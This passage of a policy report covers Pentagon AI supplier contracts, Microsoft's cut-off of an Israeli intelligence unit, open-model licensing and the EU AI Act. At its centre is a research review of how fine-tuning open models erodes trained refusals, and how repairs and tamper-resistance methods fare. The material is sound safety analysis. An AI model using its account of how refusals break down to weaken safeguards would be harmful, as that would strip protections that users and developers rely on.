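Even less is public about xAI. Fortune reported that it had accepted terms similar to Google's, as had Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. In May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with seven companies, including xAI's parent, SpaceX, according to DW. The Decoder reported Oracle as the eighth in *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. It gave the announced standard as "lawful operational use" and presumed that the other companies had accepted OpenAI's terms, which OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer to every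 lab. But if the reports about Google are correct, companies can work under the same general standard with quite different control over their filters, so xAI's position remains unknown.

Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT on August 31 to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini.

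The July 2025 contracts give some idea of what these suppliers can learn about military use. Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract as large as Anthropic's to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon could brief the companies on its "operational missions and threats". The companies would comment on its AI strategy, join its staff in simulated scenarios and forecast the risks of future models. Google would also lead seminars on responsible AI.

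A supplier in this position can warn a customer about a model's weaknesses before anyone relies on it, but the customer chooses what to include in a briefing, so briefings cannot replace logs. Khlaaf told The Intercept that asking companies to judge the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section like the one in OpenAI's contract. This may not mean much, because the government had not yet released the two companies' agreements for classified networks.

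### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft has used its power as a host to withdraw service, as the spyware company Paragon did when it cut off Italy. Israel's defense ministry was a commercial customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud and of its AI services, such as translation. In January 2025, The Guardian and other outlets reported on the Israeli military's reliance on Microsoft during the war in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the relationship with help from an outside firm. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI services to harm people, or that the ministry had broken the company's terms.

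On August 6, after an investigation with the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, the Guardian published a more specific allegation that the intelligence unit Unit 8200 had stored intercepted phone calls between Palestinians on Azure since 2022. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts that the unit turned to Microsoft because it lacked the infrastructure to hold an entire population's calls, and that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and on August 15 the company opened a formal review under the law firm Covington & Burling.

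On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled specific cloud storage and AI services. Smith (2025) explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and emails, and had not opened any of the ministry's files. The records supported parts of The Guardian's reporting, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

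Microsoft thus relied on a newspaper to learn what was happening on its own servers. Smith's explanation suggests that the obstacle was a promise not to read customers' data, rather than a technical barrier. Most customers want that promise, and a hospital would not store patient files with a host that felt free to read them. But the promise limited the review in May to documents and interviews, and that review cleared a customer that had reportedly been storing intercepted calls for about three years. Microsoft had even less information outside its own cloud, where it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

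The unit kept its data. Within days of the August report, it moved the archive out of the Netherlands and planned to transfer the calls to Amazon's cloud, according to sources who spoke to Davies and Abraham (2025) for *Israel/OPT*. IMI (2025), a German group that tracks militarization, quoted their estimate that the calls took up as much as 8,000 terabytes. Military officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data, and that its operations had not suffered. The officials had good reason to play down the loss, and moving such an archive must have taken time and money. Still, there is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped, and Microsoft's terms no longer applied to the data once it left.

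The withdrawal was also narrow. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and a critic quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) said that "the vast majority" of the company's contract with the Israeli military remained in place.

Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, sees a use for this kind of private "kill switch". Courts and governments tend to defer to security agencies, especially in wartime, so a technology company may be the only outsider able to stop an abusive program. But he asks how a company should decide which programs are abusive, and whether the same reasoning would apply to Word or Excel. He warns that if cut-offs became common, security agencies might avoid private hosts altogether, particularly foreign ones. The Pentagon had a similar worry about depending on Anthropic.

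Microsoft ended its inquiry in June 2026. Its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, sets out changes to its oversight. Microsoft will strengthen its checks before signing national security contracts, according to The National (2026). Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* also lists periodic reviews of whether customers follow the acceptable use policy, especially in conflict zones, and new channels for employees to raise concerns anonymously. These channels may be more useful than the reviews, which will have the same problem as the May 2025 review if reviewers still cannot see what customers store.

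## What happens to safety training when open models are fine-tuned

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to rely mainly on the refusals trained into them, unlike a host such as OpenAI or Microsoft. But many people who download an open model fine-tune it before using it. A hospital may train it on medical questions, for example, or a bank on loan decisions. This training can weaken the refusals, even though most of these users don't want to remove them.

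It is unclear how often fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's safety training, and by how much it usually does. In controlled experiments, such fine-tuning has raised the share of harmful requests that a model answers by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points. The few tests on published fine-tuned models show smaller changes on average, with some models answering more harmful requests and others fewer.

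### How a model learns to refuse

A developer trains a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and in doing so learns facts and skills, some of them dangerous. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given and has no special tendency to refuse. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or "instruct" model. The developer gives it example requests with good answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. In further rounds, graders compare answers. If they prefer a refusal to bomb instructions, training makes the refusal more likely and the instructions less likely.

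Fine-tuning a finished model works in much the same way. Each example has a system prompt *s* (standing instructions to the model), a user's request *u* and a target answer *a*. If θ stands for the current weights, the training looks for a change Δθ that minimizes

−Σ log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ)

where the sum runs over all the examples. In words, it makes the target answers as probable as possible. The formula contains nothing about requests outside the dataset. Suppose the examples are cooking questions with helpful answers. A change that makes the model more helpful about cooking and also about burglary scores just as well as one that leaves the burglary refusals alone. Whether the refusals survive depends on which change the training happens to find.

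### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on two models that were widely used at the time. One was Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat. The other was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service without holding the weights. The team fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions with helpful answers. They also fine-tuned Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which has questions about images. Each model went through the data once.

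The researchers gave each model the same 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that got a 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
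| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning generally weakened safety more when it changed the weights in larger steps or based each step on fewer examples. Repeating the data more often did not necessarily weaken safety further, probably because an overtrained model gets worse at answering anything. Refusals to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than other refusals in every case.

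The GPT-3.5 results show that a model hosted by its developer can lose its refusals too, although OpenAI could still have tested the fine-tuned model or filtered its output. With Llama, only the new owner can do that. Qi and colleagues also confirmed that someone who wants to remove the refusals can do so cheaply and far more completely.

### How much one before-and-after pair can show

Take Llama-2 and Alpaca. Of 330 answers, 0.3% is a single answer and 16.1% is 53, so the difference is 15.8 percentage points. If the requests are treated as a random sample of harmful requests, the standard error of that difference is

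√(0.003 × 0.997 / 330 + 0.161 × 0.839 / 330) ≈ 0.020

or about 2 points. A 95% interval extends roughly twice as far in each direction, from 12 to 20 points. So the choice of requests cannot explain the rise. With only 30 requests, the same percentages would give an interval from about 2 to 29 points, and this is why the comparisons between kinds of harm are rough. With 1,000 requests it would be about 13 to 18. (Both versions of the model got the same requests, so a paired calculation would probably give a somewhat narrower range.) None of these intervals allows for the chance that a second training run on the same data would have ended differently.

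The choice of judge can matter more than the sample size. Qi and colleagues counted only answers rated 5 as harmful. Their average ratings, 1.05 before fine-tuning and 1.79 after, imply that at most 1.3% of answers before and 4.9% after could have been rated 4. Counting those as harmful too would put the difference between 14 and 21 percentage points, so the cut-off did not create the effect.

A less accurate judge would understate the increase. If it caught 80% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, it would report 10.2% before fine-tuning and 21.2% after. The gap would shrink to 11 points, and a fifty-fold increase would look like a doubling. This calculation also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on both versions. Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, so the judge could make more errors on one version, which could hide a real change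 or produce a false one.

Language models can be unreliable judges of whether a model has refused a request. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) used three language models to label about 276,000 answers, mostly with a choice between two labels such as refusal and compliance. All three agreed on only 22% of the answers. Three judges choosing between two labels by coin toss would all agree 25% of the time. Han and Takahashi used the majority label and cautioned that the size of the differences they measured was only a rough indication.

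Refusal tests don't measure harm, even when every response is graded correctly. A model fails such a test if it gives a recipe for a poison, even if the recipe is wrong or anybody could find it in a library. The tests show that the model stopped refusing, which matters to anyone who relied on it to refuse, but they don't show that its answers would enable anyone to do more damage.

### Competing explanations

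Qi and colleagues suggested two causes. The model might forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be helpful might work directly against training it to refuse. Later researchers have proposed more specific mechanisms, several of which *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists:

- Safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so a small change at the start can turn a refusal into compliance.
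- Refusals depend on a small share of the weights, which other training easily disturbs.
- The model springs back toward its pretraining, which involved far more data than the safety training did.
- The damage depends on the new data, such as how closely it resembles the data used for safety training.

Another explanation is that a few unusual examples cause most of the damage. Each training example shifts the model's weights, and some harmless examples happen to shift them in a direction that weakens the safety training. If they were the main cause, a hospital or bank could protect its model by finding and deleting them.

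In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether screening the fine-tuning data helps, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used Qi and colleagues' test but had a different judge, GPT-4o mini, score the answers. After fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples, the model answered 76% of the harmful requests. After fine-tuning on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, it still answered 53%. Another method of choosing examples lowered the figure only to 67%, and it made matters worse for a version of the model that had received extra safety training. Screening the data can therefore help, but most of the problem remains.

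Their explanation is that the model still recognizes a harmful request, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the last ones determine the words it produces. They measured how strongly small changes in the weights affect the probability of refusing. In part of the final layer, this sensitivity rose 11-fold after the fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. The internal signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but a signal for compliance grew faster and overtook it.

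Some of the other evidence is weaker. When the researchers copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, they restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. But almost no computation remains after the final layer, so copying its activity largely copies the answer, whatever caused the problem. They also made the model begin its answers with an apology, which in one version cut the share of harmful requests answered from 60% to 2% without changing the weights. That result fits their explanation and the one about the first few words equally well. A forced apology might also make a model refuse harmless requests.

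Researchers also disagree about whether refusals occupy a separate part of the model. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found no clean separation between safety and ability. Han and Takahashi compared the internal direction associated with refusal in fine-tuned models and in the originals, and found that how far it had moved poorly predicted how much safety the model had lost. In one coding model, the direction had hardly changed, but the safety score was 13 points lower. For now, owners have to test the model's answers, because no internal measurement can replace that.

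### How the losses vary

The most dramatic figures from Guo and colleagues come from training that changed all of the model's weights. They also tried LoRA, a very common method that needs less computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over two training runs, and the model's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

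| Training on Alpaca | Harmful requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Training all the weights on 5,000 examples nearly ruined the model, leaving its MMLU score close to the roughly 25% that guessing gives. The training steps were two and a half times as large as those in the 2023 experiments on Llama-2, and each used far fewer examples. Qi and colleagues had found both kinds of change to be harmful. A company would probably notice the damage and start again.

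The last row is more worrying because the model lost only about three points on the exam but went from answering 6% of the harmful requests to 45%. An owner who checked only whether the model still worked would see little wrong. The same treatment barely affected another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which went from answering 7% of the harmful requests to 9%.

Seth and colleagues found similar variation when they used LoRA to fine-tune four models on up to five kinds of data each. The average share of harmful requests refused across seven tests fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data. Math data lowered it by at most 6 points, while Dolly's general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. With programming data, it fell by less than a point in one model and from 78% to 14% in another, Llama-3.2-3B. Refusal rates also varied between tests. After training on medical data, one model refused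 80% of the harmful requests in one test and 22% in another. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless data also weakens refusals in models that process audio.

### What people publish

Laboratory experiments show what fine-tuning can do, but developers choose their own data and settings. In January 2026, Han and Takahashi therefore collected 2,688 models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, that other people had made from four small open models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and a DeepSeek model. They kept the 1,298 whose model cards (the descriptions developers post) contained words related to fine-tuning or safety. They then used another language model to identify what the cards documented.

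Of those 1,298 cards, 1,067 described the task and 1,060 the training method, but only 362 identified the data and 147 (11%) mentioned safety. Sixty-five covered all four subjects. The share that mentioned safety was 14% among derivatives of the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

Even 147 overstates how many developers had tried to protect their users, because the researchers counted any model card that documented a safety-related intention or measure. In their list of tested models, even a card that announces the removal of refusals counts. A model whose card doesn't mention safety may still be safe, but whatever licenses or laws require of people who modify models, the next user usually cannot tell from the card whether anyone checked.

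The researchers then chose a varied selection by hand and tested 14 models from the Llama and Qwen families, including the official instruct model of each. On a 100-point safety scale, the eight other Llama models averaged 4.9 points below the official Llama model, while the four Qwen derivatives averaged 0.7 points above the official Qwen model.

The average for Llama probably exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning. One of the eight models is Meta's base model, which came before the instruct model and never had its safety training. Two others, a coding model and one trained on a content-safety dataset, differ from the instruct model by 18.3% in the measured weights, exactly as much as the base model does. The remaining five differ by less than 4%. The two were therefore probably built on the base model and had no refusals from that safety training to lose. Without these three models, the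 average loss is only 0.9 points.

This does not show that published models are safe. The official Llama model scored only 56 out of 100, so there was less safety to lose. All the models also ran with a system prompt that told them to refuse unsafe requests, which a real user might leave out. The three judges also often disagreed. One of the five remaining models had its refusals deliberately removed, yet it scored only 1.9 points below the original, so either the removal had failed or the test could not detect it.

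By contrast, all four Qwen derivatives refused more harmless requests than the original, and their average score for answering such requests fell by 20 points. One trained to use software tools gained 18 points on safety but lost 30 on harmless requests. It seems to have become more likely to refuse requests in general, so the safety gain was not much of an improvement for its users.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found changes in both directions. It compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical models broke the safety rules slightly less often on average, but only seven of the 14 improved, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM were less safe. A hospital uses one particular model, so it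 still has reason to test that model even when the average change is near zero.

### Repairing a model afterward

Several methods can restore refusals after fine-tuning. The simplest is to train the model on refusals again. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only ten refusal examples to bring the share of harmful requests answered back to zero, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Ability scores mostly held up, although one version lost 11 points on a reading test.

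A quicker method takes the difference in weights between a model with safety training and the same model without it, and adds some of that difference to the fine-tuned model. This takes seconds and requires no training, but it requires both reference models. Seth and colleagues used it to raise refusals from 14% to 68% in the Llama model that programming data had badly damaged. A slower method, which trains the model away from harmful answers, raised them to 99%. That is well above the original 78%, but a higher score isn't always better, because the average covers only harmful requests and a model that refused everything would score 100%.

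The repair has to be the right strength. Seth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which reduced the share of harmful requests it refused on one test from 87% to 58%. A carefully adjusted repair took about four seconds and raised refusals to 72%, with no loss on a medical exam. A full-strength repair lowered refusals to 14% and the exam score from about 51% to 21%.

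Han and Takahashi designed a repair method that computes a correction once from the official instruct model and applies it to any derivative. It raised the average safety score of the Llama derivatives by 8.5 points with little average loss on other measures, though three of the eight got worse overall. On derivatives of a much larger Qwen model, with 27 billion weights, it raised the safety score by 5.6 points but lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 7.6. Some of the gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers used a single judge's ratings instead of the majority verdict.

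A general safety test can also miss the risks that matter most to the new owner. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell only from 92% to 88%. The model had hardly any safeguard against unfair lending to begin with, refusing 8% of requests designed to produce it, and after fine-tuning it refused none. The share of answers to these requests that cited protected attributes such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. The reported percentages are all consistent with a test of only 24 requests, in which case refusals fell from two to none. Repairing the weights and adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran restored the 8% refusal rate, but 83% of the answers still cited protected attributes.

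There is little reason to expect these repairs to last if someone trains the model again. Seth and colleagues leave the question open, but Guo and colleagues provide indirect evidence. One of their starting models had received extra safety training on 256 examples and answered none of the harmful requests. After training on 100 harmless examples, it answered 86% of them, more than the ordinary model did after the same training. A model given extra safety training on 10,000 examples held up somewhat better, answering 60%. Anyone who trains a repaired model further therefore has to repeat the repair.

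### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Whoever fine-tunes a model can also mix examples of refusals into the new data. GPT-3.5 gave the most harmful kind of answer to 5.5% of the test requests before fine-tuning, and to 31.8% after Qi and colleagues trained it on Alpaca alone. The share was 21.8% when they included 250 safety examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. The differences among those three are well within sampling error. Including safety examples therefore reversed over a third of the increase, but using more than 250 brought no clear further reduction.

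Adding safety examples to fine-tuning data takes few resources, and a company that hosts fine-tuning can do it for every customer. When people download the weights and fine-tune the model themselves, each new owner has to choose to add the examples.

More elaborate methods change the training itself. One removes the part of each training step that conflicts with safety. Seth and colleagues used it to train a model on legal texts. The model refused 94% of harmful requests, compared with 52% after ordinary fine-tuning, and scored 10 points higher on a law exam. The method takes hours of training, and only someone who still has the fine-tuning data can use it. These results cover a single round of fine-tuning, and the next owner may fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.

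### Building in resistance before release

Only the original developer can build in a protection that works without the new owner's help. Some researchers try to train models so that later fine-tuning cannot easily remove the safeguards. In principle, this would suit open models best, but the results have been poor. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes how earlier researchers re-tested two well-known methods, RepNoise and TAR. Changing ordinary details, such as the random seed or the schedule of training steps, was enough to overturn the original conclusions. The paper extends such tests to six methods and reports that the protection weakens as training continues.

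TAR also did badly in the comparison by Seth and colleagues, where it and several other methods barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning. It takes a lot of compute, and *Deep Ignorance* reports that earlier tests found it made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Methods are hard to compare because each research team uses its own tests. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of evaluation and offers a common set of tests, which it applies to 21 open models.

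*Deep Ignorance* instead removed dangerous biology from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A keyword list flagged documents, and in some versions a small classifier then decided which of them to remove. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and the paper reports no loss of unrelated abilities. But developers must filter the data before pretraining, so the method can't be applied to existing models.

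This safeguard survived further training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, and the filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on text about the missing subjects. Casper and colleagues caution that even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars in computing time, so the step count is a poor guide to how many people could afford the training.

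The models in *Deep Ignorance* were not trained as assistants, so the experiments don't show what would happen to refusals. The experiments also measured performance on biology exam questions, not the ability to make anything dangerous. When the researchers put a relevant document in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. A method that suppresses such answers helped, but no defense held against further training combined with supplied documents. A model connected to a search engine can therefore find much of what the developer left out of its training data.

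Most of these experiments used models with one to eight billion weights, and the largest had 27 billion. The larger of OpenAI's two open models has about 120 billion. Fine-tuning might weaken refusals more or less in bigger models, and an answer from one of them could be far more useful to a criminal. Developers could test this before release, but they rarely publish the results. Casper and colleagues know of only one family of leading open models, OpenAI's, whose developer reported before release how the models behaved after hostile fine-tuning. With most other models, a hospital or bank that wants to know how its own fine-tuning affected refusals has to test the model before and after.

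## Licenses, documentation and legal duties when models are copied

A hospital that downloads an open model usually gets a license with it, and may also get an acceptable-use policy (a list of banned uses), a model card and safety test results. If the hospital publishes a fine-tuned version, it writes a new model card and chooses a license. A software company that builds an application on that version then chooses a license for the application. The original conditions reach the application's users only if both the hospital and the software company pass them on.

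Most people who publish a derivative model keep the original license label, but developers of applications almost never repeat a model's restrictions on use. The European Union has placed some duties directly on those who modify or repurpose AI, so these duties apply even if nobody copies the paperwork. However, its rules for modified models have a computing threshold that hardly any fine-tuning reaches, and its rules for high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027.

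### What the next holder must pass on

The most common licenses for open models, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, come from ordinary software. Lawyers call them permissive because they allow almost any use. Several AI companies have written their own licenses instead, partly to restrict what people do with their models.

| Document | What someone who redistributes the model must do |
|---|---|
| Permissive license | Include the license text and keep the copyright notices |
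| Llama 4 license (Meta) | Include the agreement, display "Built with Llama" and start a derivative's name with "Llama" |
| Gemma license (Google) | Give every recipient a copy of the agreement, which restricts some uses |
| Responsible AI License (RAIL) | Keep the restrictions on use in the terms of any derivative |
| Separate use policy | Usually nothing, unless the license makes the policy binding |
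| Model card and safety tests | Usually nothing |

The Llama 4 terms come from *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats the license chain as broken when a derivative of a RAIL-licensed model has another kind of license, because the new license leaves out the required restrictions.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that Meta's use policy for Llama 3.1 is part of the model's license. A policy that a company only posts on its website is much weaker. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found an explicit license for 85% of them but a reference to a use policy for only 21%. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19% of the sample, and neither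 their model cards nor their licenses mention the usage policy that Alibaba has published for them.

A use policy normally binds people only if they have agreed to it, and US courts have been skeptical of terms posted behind a link that users don't have to click. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without requiring the recipient to accept other terms. If a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and bans surveillance uses in a separate policy, the license may well override the ban.

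Even a restriction inside the license may be hard to enforce. These licenses rely on copyright, which forbids copying without permission. But copyright protects human authorship, and Chae and colleagues think weights probably do not qualify. No court has settled the question. If Chae and colleagues are right, someone who gets the weights from a third party and never accepts the developer's terms may have no legal duty to the developer.

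It is also unclear which changes to a model create a derivative. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes Kurdish speech models that researchers fine-tuned from weights with a non-commercial license. If a programmer only converts such a model to a more compact number format, the result may or may not be a derivative, and no court has decided which changes count.

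### How restrictions disappear

On Hugging Face, the license is a label that the uploader chooses. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models there and linked derivatives to their parent models. The derivative's license label differed from its parent's in 15% of 320,065 such links.

The changes were mostly from restrictive licenses to looser ones. The researchers ordered the 20 most common licenses to best fit the direction of the changes. The Gemma license and two Llama licenses came first, and Apache 2.0 came well down the list. About 84% of the changes followed this order. Some fit is expected because the ordering was chosen to match the data, but the researchers estimate that random changes would have matched only about half the time. Gemma derivatives with a new license most often used Apache 2.0 or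 MIT, neither of which restricts use.

Google's or Meta's terms still apply when someone fine-tunes one of their models and relabels it "Apache 2.0", because that person can't grant rights they never had. But the next user sees the Apache label and has no reason to look for stricter terms.

Far more of the restrictions disappear when developers put models into applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software, for programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. They checked that each program loaded the model rather than mentioning it in a comment, and found about 136,000 projects using 6,999 models. They then compared the licenses in each pairing of a model with a project that used it. When the model had an AI-specific license such as Llama's, the project had a license of that kind in only 0.4% of pairings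 and a permissive license in nearly all the rest.

By their count, 35.5% of 362,424 links broke the model's license. That figure depends heavily on the rules used to compare licenses, as their own comparison makes clear:

| Rules applied | Links in conflict |
|---|---|
| Their own rules, which include the terms of AI licenses | 35.5% |
| The European Commission's tool for comparing licenses | 3.2% |
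| Rules from an earlier study of models on GitHub | 1.1% |

The older rules miss restrictions that exist only in AI licenses, so they are probably too lenient. The stricter count may overcount violations, because a program that loads a model by name typically downloads it from Hugging Face and does not contain a copy. The program's developer can release the code under MIT while the model stays under Meta's terms. Jewitt and colleagues accept this but read AI licenses as requiring the application to include the original terms too. If the developer never distributed the weights, a court might not treat every omission of those terms as a breach. The 0.4% figure is more informative, because it suggests how rarely someone who reads only an application's license would learn that the model has restrictions.

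Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, reported an even higher rate, with at least one conflict in 52% of the chains linking software, models and datasets. But their count included missing licenses and technical differences between MIT and Apache 2.0, which don't concern how people may use a model. They reported 60 conflicts to developers, who had confirmed 11 and fixed eight by the time of publication. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved AI-specific licenses.

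Much of this probably comes from confusion. Wang and colleagues read license discussions and found that 21% of those about models were inquiries about licensing, compared with 4% of those about ordinary software. About half of the issues raised about models were still unresolved after two years.

Developers often neglect much simpler duties too. In a follow-up study, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 95.8% of 4,077 models with permissive labels lacked the license text. They then followed 2,104 links to applications from the few models that had both the text and a copyright notice. Only 121 of the applications (5.75%) had kept the notice. No safeguard was lost, since permissive licenses don't restrict use, but developers who don't copy a one-line notice are unlikely to copy several pages of banned uses.

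### Model cards and safety tests

A model card usually has no legal force, but it is often the only place a later user can learn how the model was tested. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of all models had no card. When a derivative and its parent both had one, the derivative's card was on average about half as long. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

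A short model card would do little harm if it led readers to the parent model's card. But Jewitt and colleagues report that only 29.6% of the models on Hugging Face name a base model. Some of the others are original models with no parent to name, but when a derivative doesn't name its base model, its users cannot trace it back to whatever the original developer wrote about safety.

Chae and colleagues examined 500 popular models and found that 75% had some safety-related content in their documentation, though often only a general warning that the model might produce harmful text. Derivatives seem to do much worse, since 11% of the cards in Han and Takahashi's survey mentioned safety.

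If a developer copies the parent model's test results in full into the derivative's model card, they will be accurate for the parent but may be wrong for the derivative. A safety test measures one set of weights, usually with a particular system prompt and perhaps with filters around the model. Fine-tuning changes those weights and often weakens refusals. Developers may also merge the model with another or connect it to tools that let it act on its answers, and the original tests may not have covered these changes.

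Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that the gap between the model that was tested and the one in use widens with each generation of derivatives, and that nothing ensures anyone tests a derivative before people use it. They want to keep the weights of the most capable models private. They rely mainly on experiments in which researchers deliberately removed safeguards, which often does more damage than ordinary fine-tuning.

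The original tests still have some value. If a model lacks the knowledge needed to make a pathogen, training it on hospital notes is unlikely to add it. Results about knowledge are therefore more likely to hold for a derivative than results about refusals. Tests of hostile fine-tuning, like those OpenAI published for its open models, also give a rough idea of how harmful a derivative could be.

### Meta's ban on military use

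Meta's use policy for Llama prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body, had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to create ChatBIT, which they designed to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. Their June 2024 paper did not specify whether anyone had put the model into service.

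Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorized and violated its policy. It also said that a single outdated model mattered little, given how much China was spending on its own AI. Both points are reasonable. The Reuters report showed that researchers linked to the army had used Llama, but not that the army gained much from it, and China has since produced far better open models.

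Three days after the report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defense and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. This required an exception to the policy. Meta later extended similar access to allied governments.

Once the weights were public, the ban could not stop the Chinese researchers from running the model. Meta had no account to close and could not withdraw their copy. It learned of the project after they had published a paper about it. Meta could in theory have sued, but it would have had to persuade a court to enforce its use policy against an institute of the Chinese army.

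The ban probably did affect organizations that care about their contracts. A US defense contractor with a legal department would not build a product on a model whose license forbade it, and the exception would have been largely pointless if such companies had been ignoring the ban. Until November 2024, then, the ban restrained the American military's suppliers more than it restrained the Chinese army. It also gave Meta a basis for calling the Chinese use unauthorized, which may have helped its reputation.

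Meta could make the exception alone because the ban was its own policy. A company that relies on such a ban depends on the developer's willingness to keep it and on the next user's honesty.

### Changing what a system is for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most duties on the "provider" of an AI system, normally whoever develops it and brings it to market under their own name. Under Article 25, someone else takes over that role if they put their name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

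For example, a bank might license a general office assistant and start using it to decide who gets a loan. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use under the Act, so the bank would become the provider, even if it had not fine-tuned anything. It would have to manage the risks, document the system, arrange for human oversight and show that the system is accurate enough. A bank that built its own system from downloaded weights would already be the provider under the ordinary definition.

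The original provider must then cooperate, for instance by handing over technical information, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier can therefore use its terms to leave the bank with all the duties and less information.

Article 25 does not yet apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments to the Act took effect on July 27, 2026. The amended *Article 113* postpones the part of the Act that contains Article 25 until December 2, 2027 for listed high-risk uses such as credit scoring. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes a separate postponement for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

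### The one-third rule for modified models

The amendments did not change the starting date of the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. Those rules have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

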